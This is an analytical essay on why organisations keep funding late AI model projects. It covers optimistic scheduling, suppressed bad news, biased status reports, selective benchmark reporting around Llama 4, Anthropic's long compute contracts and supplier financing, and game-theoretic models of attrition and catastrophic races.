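An executive deciding whether to continue developing a delayed model needs to know the remaining cost and the chance of success, and usually has to get both figures from the people whose work is late. Marriott, Hilton, Budget Rent-a-Car and AMRIS tried to build a reservation system together, called CONFIRM, which failed at a cost of $125 million. Senior managers claimed that the project's true condition had surprised them, and blamed employees for not reporting it in time. Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, think the companies could have stopped or redirected CONFIRM earlier if senior executives had known its status and been willing to deal with it.

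The executive may never hear about a delay, or may hear about it and change nothing. Often the problem starts earlier, when someone sets a deadline the team could never have met.

### Dates set too early

People tend to believe that their own project will go to plan even when they know that most similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students close to finishing their theses to predict when they would hand them in. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, or 64% longer. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted.

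The students also predicted how long they would need if everything went as poorly as possible. The average was 48.6 days, which was still a week too short, and only about half of them finished within their own worst-case estimate. These averages leave out four students who had not finished two semesters later, so the true error was larger.

Students who expected to take longer usually did (a correlation of 0.77), so the predictions did contain information. In later experiments, Buehler and colleagues recorded people thinking aloud as they made predictions. The participants mostly described how the work ahead would go and said little about how long earlier tasks had taken. They tended to blame past delays on outside events that were unlikely to recur. Observers made more use of a person's record and overestimated how long that person would take.

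A thesis is one person's work, but the paper also cites a 1970 study of engineers who predicted in groups when equipment overhauls in power stations would finish. Their predictions were consistently too early.

Other dates are too early on purpose. *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) uses the term "strategic misrepresentation" for deliberately understating costs or overstating benefits to win approval. A consultant told Flyvbjerg about an engineer whose cost estimates were always too low. When the consultant asked why, the engineer replied that nobody would build anything if they knew the true figures.

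Flyvbjerg and Kahneman argued about the two explanations, honest optimism and deception, in 2003 and later agreed that both operate. Deception explains more, and optimism less, as money and political pressure increase. Overruns alone don't show how much each contributes, because both make projects late and over budget. Admissions like the engineer's are better evidence of deception, but they come mostly from public works. An AI research team that competes with other teams for chips has a similar reason to promise an early date, though this is an inference from its incentives.

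Understating a project's cost can get it finished even when executives later make the right decision about whether to continue. The hypothetical developer in the first section should never have started an $800 million project with an expected benefit of $400 million, but was right to finish it once most of the money had been spent. A research team that had promised to finish for $350 million could have led the company into that position. Flyvbjerg quotes a similar remark by Kahneman that planners know organisations rarely abandon projects merely because of overruns.

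Overruns are common in information technology. Keil and colleagues cite research by McKinsey and the University of Oxford, which found that large IT projects typically ran 45% over budget and delivered 56% less value than predicted. A 2003 review of studies by Moløkken and Jørgensen found that software projects took 30–40% more effort than expected on average. These averages can mislead, because Flyvbjerg reports that project outcomes in general follow a power law, so extreme overruns are rare but much more common than they would be under a bell curve. A company that adds 40% to every schedule would cover the average software project but still be unprepared for the worst ones.

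### Reluctance to report bad news

Senior managers often take weeks, months or even years to become fully aware that a large project is going wrong, according to *Why didn't somebody tell me?*, an experimental study of how people report on troubled projects.

Psychologists use the term "mum effect" for people's reluctance to pass on bad news, especially to their superiors. Park (2007), in *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects*, traces the term to Rosen and Tesser, whose 1970 laboratory experiment found that people were more reluctant to pass on bad news than good. People may keep quiet to protect themselves, to spare the listener, or because they think speaking up is inappropriate.

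*Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) draws on earlier research to model this reluctance in software projects. The version that Park describes comes from studies of whistle-blowing and has three steps. Someone who notices a problem first judges whether anyone ought to report it, then whether that is their own responsibility, and finally how willing they are to do it. The problem can go unreported at any step. An engineer who sees strange results in a training run may take them for ordinary noise, assume that another team will raise the matter, or accept the responsibility and still say nothing.

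Smith and colleagues tested their model in an experiment that varied how much harm would follow if nobody spoke up and how much wrongdoing the participant had seen. Fifteen years later, *The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment almost exactly. As before, people who thought that someone should report the news felt more responsible for reporting it, though only inside the organisation. Wrongdoing no longer had a significant effect on how responsible they felt. Feeling responsible made them more reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command, whereas in the original experiment it had made them less reluctant. The model's final step, from feeling responsible to telling the boss, is therefore its least certain part.

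MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* describes an experiment in which people were less likely to report a possible problem if they thought it was their own fault, or if they thought there was still time to fix it. A manager at a large car company described a rule among its engineers: "don't tell someone you have a problem unless you have the solution". Executives can do the most about a problem if they learn of it early, say six months before the deadline, but that is also when engineers have the most reason to hope they can fix it quietly.

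In most of these experiments, people said what they would do in an imaginary project, so the results are better evidence of why people stay silent than of how often they do. But even a modest reluctance to speak up matters in an organisation with many layers of management. If a warning has to pass through four people and each passes it on 80% of the time, it reaches the top only 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

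### How often status reports are biased

Keil and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a status report may be wrong. The manager may misjudge the project's condition, or the report may be biased, meaning that the manager judges the condition correctly but describes it differently.

In the best-known estimate of bias, Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) concluded that project managers slant 60% of their reports and that the slant is about twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. Of every 100 reports, about 40 would then be too optimistic, 20 too pessimistic and 40 free of deliberate slant. A manager might slant a report pessimistically to get more staff, for example.

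The 60% is an informed estimate of how managers behave, and Keil and colleagues write that the exact frequency of misreporting is unknown. According to their 2014 paper, the figures came from a simulation model based on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 managers, and they applied to high-risk projects. MIT Sloan Management Review says that the researchers reviewed the "records" of 56 experienced managers, which sounds as if they had compared real reports with the facts. Keil co-wrote the original study and both later accounts, so the 2014 description deserves more trust because it is more detailed.

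Surveys better indicate where bias is most likely. Iacovou, Thompson and Smith (2009) surveyed 561 project managers and found that an executive's power, the manager's trust in that executive and the quality of the executive's communication all influenced how selectively managers reported. *Biased project status reports* (2009) describes a survey of 91 professionals at government agencies, who were more likely to slant reports on large, important and weakly controlled projects. A company's next frontier model is certainly large and important. In another study, managers said they would be less truthful about a project if it was the "brainchild" of a senior executive who had repeatedly championed it. The executives with the most reason to escalate may therefore get the least accurate reports.

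Checking the reports more closely does not always help. Keil and colleagues interviewed 95 people about nine projects at the agencies of one American state, where an oversight board could cut off a project's funding. The board had rated eight of the nine "green", or routine, when the researchers selected them. In some projects, the team thought the auditors' questions were unfair and began to answer defensively. The auditors took this for incompetence or deception and asked for more, which made the team even more guarded. The study had no unaudited projects for comparison, so it cannot show that audits do more harm than good, but it does show that misreporting can continue under regular audits.

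### Executives who ignore warnings

Senior managers sometimes receive warnings and do not act on them. For *Blowing the Whistle*, Keil (1998) interviewed 42 auditors of information systems about troubled projects and asked roughly 30 of them about whistle-blowing. Several had warned senior managers and seen no result. One had written many critical reports before managers took the auditor out to lunch, expressed their appreciation and said they no longer needed the auditor's services. Keil called this unwillingness to hear bad news the "deaf effect". Another auditor's warning, however, led a company's board to cancel a project.

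Ignoring a warning can look reasonable. One auditor thought executives had not believed a warning because the project manager, the head of information systems and the head of operations were all telling them something different. Executives who trust three managers close to the work over one auditor are weighing the evidence in an ordinary way, but they are mistaken if they treat the three as independent sources when all of them may have the same reason to be optimistic. Keil's interviews concern projects that the auditors considered troubled, so we can't tell from them how often executives are right to dismiss a warning.

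Who delivers the warning also matters. In the role-playing experiment in *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006), participants were willing to scale back the project if they thought a warning was relevant, but that judgment depended partly on the messenger's credibility and gender. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a follow-up study in which people were more likely to ignore a messenger who had no official role in reporting problems. An engineer who is the first to see that a model is failing may therefore be easier to ignore than a risk manager who hears of it a month later.

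HealthCare.gov, the American government's health insurance website, failed when it opened on 1 October 2013. An outside consulting firm had warned of many of the site's problems in late March, and some high-ranking White House officials heard about its report in April, about six months before the launch, according to press accounts that MIT Sloan Management Review cites. Some lawmakers said Congress was still hearing in September that the project was on track.

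### Schedule chicken

When a project has several teams, each has another reason to keep quiet about delays. *The Liar's Club* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) describes weekly meetings at a large American defence contractor where every project leader hid that their own part was late. Each hoped that someone else would have to admit a problem first, which would push back the deadline for everyone. Staff called the meeting "the liars' club". This kind of contest is usually called schedule chicken, after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, but both crash if neither swerves.

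Ford and Sterman compare the teams to suspects in a prisoner's dilemma. If every team hides its faults, the schedule stands and nobody is blamed yet. A team that exposes another's faults does better still, because the deadline moves and it can repair its own work unnoticed while the other team takes the blame. If every team exposes the rest, management is angry with all of them. If the teams met only once, each would gain by exposing the others. But they will work together again tomorrow and on the next project, and an exposed team can retaliate, so they keep quiet about each other's faults even though this harms the company.

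This silence helps explain the "90% syndrome", in which a project seems about 90% complete near its deadline, then stalls and takes about twice as long as planned. Ford and Sterman studied two chip design projects at a leading semiconductor company. One, Python, was scheduled to take 39 weeks. It was 73% complete at the deadline, then progressed at half its earlier speed and finished in week 69. The other, Rattlesnake, was reported to be 79% complete at its deadline in week 34 and finished in week 81.

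The percentages are misleading because they include work that a team will have to redo. Standard project monitoring compares the time and money spent on each task with that task's budget. *The rework cycle*, published by the Project Management Institute, a professional body, argues that this leaves out rework. When a team finds a fault and hides it, the faulty task stays in the "complete" column and other teams build on it.

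To estimate the harm done by hiding faults, Ford and Sterman simulated the Python project with a computer model they describe in a companion paper. They compared a version in which the earlier teams reported every fault they found with one in which those teams hid every one.

| Simulated Python project | Teams report every fault | Teams hide every fault |
|---|---|---|
| Finish, against a 39-week plan | about week 62 | about week 77 |
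| Total work, as a share of the project's scope | 134% | 200% |
| Errors left in the finished product, as a share of scope | under 1% | 6.8% |

For most of the original schedule, the project appeared to move faster with concealment than with honest reporting. Then testing exposed the hidden faults, and the reported share of completed work fell for about ten weeks. The project finished 23 weeks late even with honest reporting, because the original schedule was far too short, and concealment added another 15 weeks.

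Concealment also removes much of the benefit of working in parallel. When the simulated teams overlapped their work by 50% more, the project finished almost 30 weeks sooner if they were honest, but only 11 weeks sooner if they hid every fault they found, because more work already depended on the faults by the time anyone revealed them. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions. Ford and Sterman estimated that the real Python teams hid about half of the faults they found, but had no direct count.

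### When the delay comes to light

Suppose an AI company plans to release a model in week 30. The data team must deliver the training data by week 8, and the pretraining team must have its code ready by then. Pretraining then takes 12 weeks. The post-training team must have its tools ready by week 20, when it starts eight weeks of work on the model. Testing takes the last two weeks.

By week 4, each team knows how late it will be. The data team will be two weeks late, the pretraining team four and the post-training team six. The teams are preparing in parallel, so their delays overlap instead of adding up to 12 weeks. Pretraining can start in week 12 and finish in week 24, the post-training tools will be ready in week 26, and the company can release the model in week 36, six weeks late. The three teams together have enough information in week 4 to work out this release date, but each reports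 that it is on schedule.

| Week | New delay that a team admits | Official release date | Delay still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | Week 30 | 6 weeks |
| 8 | Data team: 2 weeks | Week 32 | 4 weeks |
| 10 | Pretraining team: 2 weeks | Week 34 | 2 weeks |
| 24 | Post-training team: 2 weeks | Week 36 | None |

In week 8 the data team has nothing to deliver and must admit its delay. That gives the pretraining team two extra weeks, so it later has to admit only two of the four weeks it is behind. By then the post-training team has gained four weeks and also admits only two, although it was the furthest behind. The executive sees three small, equal delays and learns the full extent of the problem 20 weeks after the teams could have reported it.

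If the company had known this in week 4, it could have moved engineers to the post-training tools. If they had finished the tools two weeks sooner, in week 24, the company could have released the model in week 34. Extra help for the data team would not have brought the release forward, although that team was the first to admit a delay.

Hiding a fault does more harm than hiding a delay. Suppose only the data team is late, and it delivers on time in week 8 by concealing a fault that would take two weeks to repair. Pretraining runs as planned, and the post-training team discovers the fault in week 22, 73% of the way through the schedule. If the fault is serious enough to require a new run, the company must spend two weeks on the repair, 12 on pretraining, eight on post-training and two on testing. It releases the model in week 46 instead of week 32. On a cluster of the size described in the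 first section, the repeated run alone would cost about $400 million.

### What is hard to hide in AI development

The evidence so far comes from government agencies, software projects, manufacturers and experiments. None of these studies measured status reporting inside a frontier AI company, so the 60% estimate and the results of the chip simulation may not apply there.

Some failures are probably harder to hide in AI development than in those settings. Throughout pretraining, software records the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Researchers can compare the loss curve with predictions based on smaller runs. If people outside the pretraining team can see the curve, the team cannot easily claim that a stalled run is going well. Shared tests provide a similar check when colleagues can run them on the same saved version of the model.

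But the curve may not show that the data lacks examples of an important skill or that users will dislike the model's manner, and it cannot show how many rounds of post-training remain. A manager who says "one more round" may be deceiving the executive, or may be sincere, as the students were about their theses.

A team can also choose which results to show. Suppose version A of a model scores 80 on a conversation test and 60 on a programming test, while version B scores 65 and 75. Each averages 70. If the team reports A's conversation score and B's programming score, the average becomes 77.5, although neither version performs that well. Both reported scores are genuine, so someone who checks them one at a time will find nothing wrong.

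### The Llama 4 benchmarks

Meta released its language model Llama 4 in April 2025. Yann LeCun, the company's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*, he said that, to get better results, the team had used different models for different benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models.

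Outsiders had already found one such case. LMArena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, ranked second there. Meta released a different version to the public, which ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

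Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, had denied a different accusation in April 2025. He wrote that the company had not trained Llama 4 on test sets, which would have let the model learn the answers in advance. He attributed the uneven quality users noticed to software that still needed adjusting. His denial and LeCun's account can both be true, because a team can pick the best version for each test without training any version on the answers.

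LeCun's account needs some caution. He was leaving to start a company based on a rival approach, and he may have been repeating what colleagues told him. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he had almost no involvement in Meta's language models after the first Llama. LMArena's findings support him on one benchmark but do not show that the team did the same on others.

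It is also unclear whether anyone deceived Meta's leadership. LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was "really upset", lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. Zuckerberg might have believed the scores and then learned how the team had produced them, but he might equally have known already and been angry about the public embarrassment.

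If Llama 4 was not good enough in April, Meta could have announced a delay over its performance. The flattering scores gained Meta very little time, because outsiders could download the model and, as The Decoder notes, the problem came out almost immediately. Outsiders usually cannot check an unreleased model's scores, so an executive who doubts them has to rely on the company's own staff to do it.

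## How contracts, debt and rivals make stopping costly

An executive who gets accurate reports and ignores past spending may still find that stopping a late model saves little money. The company may owe rent on its computers whether or not it uses them, and its backers may prefer advancing more money to writing off what they have already put in. Meanwhile, a rival may be winning its customers. These factors all affect future money, so even an executive who applies the forward-looking test correctly has to consider them.

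### Contracts signed before the model exists

Until a company signs a take-or-pay contract, the price of the computing power is part of C, the remaining cost. After signing, the company owes the money whether it continues or stops, so the price is no longer part of C and is sunk before the company pays it.

The hypothetical developer in the first section needed $300 million to finish its late model. When the chance of earning $1 billion fell to 0.25, it should have stopped, because the expected benefit was only $250 million. Now suppose that $250 million of the remaining cost is for computing power the developer has already contracted to buy, and the other $50 million is for salaries. Stopping saves only the salaries. If the chips have no other use, continuing is worth $200 million, so the developer should finish the model, even though stopping would have been right before it signed the contract.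 But if another company would rent the chips for $220 million, the developer should rent them out and stop.

The effect of a contract therefore depends on how easily the company can leave it and on what else the chips can do. Tom's Hardware went through the exit terms in Anthropic's S-1, and these are five of the largest agreements:

| Supplier | Amount | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161.2bn | Only after a default |
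| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5bn, to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110bn, to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn, into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed deliveries |

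In a draft prospectus covered in Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026), Anthropic wrote of its terms with Google, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade, and said about 80% of this was either non-cancellable or owed regardless of use.

By 10 November, Anthropic's total commitments were $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is nearly double the figure from six weeks earlier, but the two are not comparable because the newer one covers purchases and leases running as far as 2045. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases such as Broadcom's, are a better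 measure of growth. Tom's Hardware reports that these rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion six months later.

Anthropic books much of its computing capacity years in advance, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). When executives decide whether a particular model deserves another training run, most of the spending may therefore already be committed.

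*Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2010) describes the same gap between the real and the formal decision in large Dutch railway projects. The Betuweroute is a freight line of about 160 kilometres from the port of Rotterdam. The government included it in its plans in 1990 and agreed with Germany to connect the two networks, but never fully considered carrying more freight by inland waterway. Parliament approved the line in 1994, and a later review did not change the outcome. An order for chips can commit an AI company in a similar way, though less firmly, because chips have more uses than a freight line.

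### What an idle cluster costs

One of Anthropic's contracts has a public monthly price. SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, rents Anthropic capacity at its Colossus data centres. Willison (2026) reproduces the passage on this deal from SpaceX's own share filing. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. If the whole cluster stood idle, the rent for each day would be

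$1.25 billion × 12 ÷ 365 = $41 million

Rent during a two-week pause would come to $575 million, and the notice period alone would cost $3.7 billion. The two companies have since enlarged the deal. Tom's Hardware puts the fee at about $3.1 billion a month, or about $102 million a day, once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, probably in December 2026.

The price per chip is less certain. Particle.news' *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX $1.25 Billion Monthly for Colossus Compute* reports that the original deal covered roughly 220,000 chips. That works out at about $7.80 per chip-hour, nearly four times the $2 implied by the estimates for Grok 4. Anthropic may be paying a high price for scarce capacity, or the chip count may omit some of that capacity. Renting 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day at the lower price and $18.7 million at the higher one.

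The company owes rent on the chips whether or not it resumes training, so the rent is no reason to resume. The loss from a pause is the value of the work the chips would otherwise have done. That value could be far more than the rent if the model is nearly ready, or almost nothing if the next run is likely to fail.

A pause in training doesn't have to leave chips idle. Anthropic describes its computing in a filing as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research or customers, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. If so, it could use much of the capacity from a paused training run to serve paying customers. But Anthropic also warns in the filing that leased equipment may prove poorly suited to its needs. And a company that distrusts a model enough to stop all use of it cannot use the chips to serve that model to customers.

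### Debt and suppliers who finance their customers

Much larger companies build many of the data centres that AI developers rent. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Alphabet reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments, as well as $152 billion of leases that have not started and other obligations. These cover energy and inventory as well as computing capacity. Some of that capacity will serve Anthropic, so adding Alphabet's commitments to Anthropic's would count some of the same computing twice.

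The four companies used to fund their investments comfortably from their own earnings. Their free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell to $62.4 billion over the latest twelve months, from $209.1 billion a year earlier. They and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Bondholders expect repayment whether a data centre is full or empty, so an owner with a half-empty building has good reason to keep its remaining tenants, even if that means offering them easier terms.

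Some suppliers take on part of the customer's risk. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), which retells a Fortune report, describes a $63 billion deal from October. Three banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company, which buys Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can sell the equipment, and Broadcom covers any shortfall between the sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding debt. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion to bring the total to $29 billion, and the lenders would lose the remaining $11 billion. Broadcom's maximum liability could reach about $43 billion.

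Under a separate deal from March 2026, Anthropic may cover its quarterly lease payments to Broadcom by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Amazon has provided a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. Reuters reports that the chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside its supply contract. Observer reports that Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the buyers in a $26 billion private share sale.

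These arrangements can make sense for both sides, since the supplier sells more chips and the developer gets capacity it could not otherwise finance. But they also expose suppliers to greater losses if the developer cuts back. An ordinary supplier would lose future orders, while Broadcom might also have to honour its guarantee as its notes and shares fell in value. Anthropic told investors that the interests of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which invest in it, supply it and compete with it, "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Still, suppliers with a stake in Anthropic have good reason to encourage it to keep buying computing power.

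### Paying to finish a project nobody would have started

The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" to describe state-owned firms that kept losing money because the government always rescued them. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995) that private investors who care only about profit can also end up rescuing bad projects.

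Suppose some projects are quick and others slow, and an investor cannot tell them apart at the start. Both kinds need $10 billion to start. A quick project returns $14 billion after a year. A slow one returns nothing after a year, but if the investor adds another $10 billion, it returns $15 billion.

Nobody would knowingly spend $20 billion to get $15 billion back. But once the first $10 billion is spent, a rational investor spends the other $10 billion, because finishing reduces the total loss from $10 billion to $5 billion. The hypothetical developer was right to finish its late model for the same reason.

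The founders can foresee this, and they know which kind of project they have. They enjoy the salaries and prestige of a completed project even if the investor loses money, so founders of slow projects apply for funding along with everyone else. If 70% of applicants are quick, the investor still earns an average of 0.7 × $4 billion − 0.3 × $5 billion, or $1.3 billion per project. It could earn $4 billion on every project if it could commit never to pay a second time, because founders of slow projects would then stay away. But it cannot make that threat credible, because carrying it out would cost $5 billion each time.

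Dewatripont and Maskin found that splitting finance among investors can harden the budget constraint. Suppose the first investor has only $10 billion, and a slow project needs another $10 billion from a second investor. The first investor would have to share the proceeds, so it has less reason to supervise the project carefully before the rescue. If weaker supervision reduces the return on a slow project from $15 billion to $9 billion, nobody will put in the second $10 billion. Founders of slow projects expect this and don't apply for funding.

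A supplier that has guaranteed its customer's debts is in much the same position as the large investor. In the guarantee example, a default would cost Broadcom $9 billion. If lending Anthropic another $5 billion would prevent the default, the loan would be worth making even if Broadcom expected to get only $1 billion back, whereas a bank with no previous involvement would refuse to make it.

No such rescue has happened, and the existing terms are not especially soft. The interest rate on Broadcom's convertible notes rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, and the lender can then convert them into shares at a 15% discount. Anthropic also has plenty of money. At the end of June 2026 it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of $141 billion raised in total, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its November share offering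 raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It can therefore keep funding a doubtful project for a long time without asking anyone, as could the cash-rich drug firms that persisted with weak candidates. The soft budget constraint would matter more if that money ran low.

### The price of a week's delay

In June 2026, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, gave another reason for haste while objecting to government limits on who could use new models. He argued that developers recoup a significant share of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink (quoted in another post by Willison, 2026). Every week of delay therefore shortens the period of high earnings.

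Suppose the hypothetical developer's $1 billion would come in evenly over the 20 weeks before a rival releases something better, and the rival's release date stays fixed. Each week of delay then removes $50 million from V. With the original 0.4 chance of success and $300 million still to spend, the project is worth $100 million without a delay. Each week of delay reduces the expected benefit by $20 million, so after five weeks the project is worth nothing, even if the delay adds no other costs.

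A short earning period gives a developer reason to release a finished model quickly, even if it could use more testing. It is also a reason to abandon a model that is far behind schedule, because there may be little left to earn by the time it is ready. An executive who cites the short earning period to argue against more tests ought to accept it as a reason to abandon a model that is six months late.

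The calculation overstates the cost of delay for a company that already sells a good model. If a new model would bring in $50 million a week and the old one earns $35 million a week from the same customers, a week's delay costs $15 million. If rivals are also late, the developer still gets its months of strong sales, but later, and loses much less.

Anthropic's results suggest that falling behind for a few months is expensive but not disastrous. According to thezvi, customers disliked several of its models around the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% in three months, though more slowly than before. This evidence is rough, because total revenue doesn't show how much any single model earned, and a chip shortage or the summer season may also have slowed growth.

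### Wars of attrition

Rivalry can keep companies spending even when they would all prefer that everyone stopped. Game theorists model this as a war of attrition, a game that the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced in the 1970s to explain long contests between animals. In the two-player version, each company pays c per unit of time to stay in. When one gives up, the other wins a prize worth V. Neither gets back what it spent.

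Suppose a company's rival has a probability h per unit of time of quitting. If the company stays for a short time dt, it pays c dt and wins the prize with probability h dt, so its expected gain is hV dt. If hV were greater than c, the company would stay for as long as it took. If hV were less than c, it would quit at once. In a balanced contest, where both companies may quit at any moment, neither can strictly prefer one choice, so

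hV = c, and therefore h = c/V

Each company quits at this rate, so the chance per unit of time that at least one quits is 2c/V, and the contest lasts V/(2c) on average. Together they spend 2c per unit of time, so their expected total spending is 2c × V/(2c) = V, the full value of the prize.

With a prize of $100 billion and a cost of $50 billion a year each, either company quits at a rate of 0.5 a year. The contest lasts one year on average and costs the two companies $100 billion. But it can go on for much longer:

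| Years since the start | Chance that both companies are still in | Joint spending by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | $100bn |
| 2 | 14% | $200bn |
| 3 | 5% | $300bn |

After two years, each company has spent as much as the prize is worth. Staying for another month costs $4.2 billion and offers about a 4.2% chance of winning $100 billion, just as it did on the first day. Past spending doesn't affect this calculation. But to an outsider, two companies that have together spent twice the value of the prize and are still going would appear to be committing the sunk-cost fallacy.

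In principle, an observer could tell a war of attrition from the sunk cost fallacy by tracking how likely companies are to quit as their losses grow. In a war of attrition, that likelihood stays constant, while a company caught in the fallacy should become less likely to quit. But measuring this would take many contests, and the AI industry has had only a few large competitors.

Long contracts make such a contest last longer. Suppose 80% of each company's $50 billion in annual spending is non-cancelable and the capacity has no other use. Quitting then saves only $10 billion a year, so the quitting rate falls to 0.1 and the average contest lasts five years. In that time the two companies pay $500 billion, of which they could have avoided only $100 billion. A contract may also help the company that signs it, because a rival may give up sooner if it sees that the signer would save little by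 quitting. In another solution to the equations, one company never quits and the other, knowing this, leaves immediately.

The model fits AI development badly in some respects. It has only one winner, but several companies already sell frontier models. Observer cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic and OpenAI together receive 86% of what American businesses spend on language models through direct software connections. The market is concentrated, but neither company has had to drive out the other to earn billions from it.

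The companies also earn revenue during the contest. If each spends $50 billion a year and earns $40 billion, the net cost of staying is $10 billion and the quitting rate is again only 0.1. If revenue exceeds spending, neither has a reason to leave, and there is no war of attrition. A company can also stop training the largest models and sell cheaper ones, which is an option between staying and leaving.

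### Races that could end in catastrophe

In a war of attrition, the worst outcome is wasted money. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the intellectual work people can) in which the first company to deploy it might cause a disaster for everyone. Tan finds that making the possible disaster larger does not slow the race.

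A simplified example shows how a rival can make waiting costly. Suppose deployment has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each company $2 trillion. Otherwise, whoever deploys first wins $100 billion and the other gets nothing. The company that deploys first expects to lose $110 billion (0.9 × $100 billion − 0.1 × $2 trillion). If it waits and its rival deploys, it expects to lose $200 billion, because it bears the same risk with no chance of the prize. Deploying first is better by $90 billion. If the catastrophe is ten times as costly, the expected losses become $1.91 trillion and $2 trillion, but the difference is still $90 billion because the company bears the risk of catastrophe either way. Both companies would be better off if neither deployed.

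Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which companies deploy despite an expected loss. The region grows with the size of the possible catastrophe, because a larger catastrophe makes more deployments expected losses but doesn't deter companies from any of them.

The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. If waiting gave an even chance that the rival would also hold back, the expected loss from waiting would fall to $100 billion, and waiting would be better than deploying. The size of the disaster would then matter again. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint can be stable if the risk outweighs the advantage of being first. Their model covers a choice made before the race begins, while Tan considers one made during it. Which analysis applies to AI companies depends largely on how the companies expect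 their rivals to respond.

There is evidence for both views. thezvi concludes from Anthropic's S-1 that the company will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI development, which fits Tan's assumptions. But The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, which a company in the race Tan describes would have no reason to do. Tan also assumes that the second-place company gets almost nothing, which does not seem to match the current market.

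In Tan's model, either making the first company legally liable for the catastrophe or sharing the prize with whoever comes second can close the suicide region. The liability would have to be at least twice the cost of the catastrophe, which no company could pay if the catastrophe were large. After the worst disasters, there might also be nobody left to collect it. Tan accepts that the liability could not be enforced after an existential disaster, and relies on the threat of it to deter companies beforehand.

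Gan models a different way to reduce the risk, in which a single developer takes computing power from customers to increase safety research and can still keep to its original schedule for new capabilities. The developer starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and a deadline represents the threat that a rival will overtake it. In the main scenario, Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Moving computing power to safety research early reduces that chance to 51%, but customers receive 11.5% less service over the development period than they otherwise would have.

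Gan based these probabilities on judgments about risk, and they apply only to the scenario, so they are not forecasts. But the comparison suggests that a developer could spend more on safety by accepting lower sales instead of a later release, even if, as is commonly argued, it must not fall behind. Taking computing power from capability research may also slow that research less than one would expect. Under Gan's baseline assumption, halving its share of computing power slows it to 71% of its former pace, not 50%.

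### Whether demand justifies the spending

Companies may also be spending so much because customers want the product. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 1,368% higher than a year earlier, while its computing costs rose by 300%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Anthropic made its first operating profit that quarter, close to $1 billion. Observer reports that computing and infrastructure cost the company 251% of its revenue in early 2025 and 48% in the second quarter of 2026.

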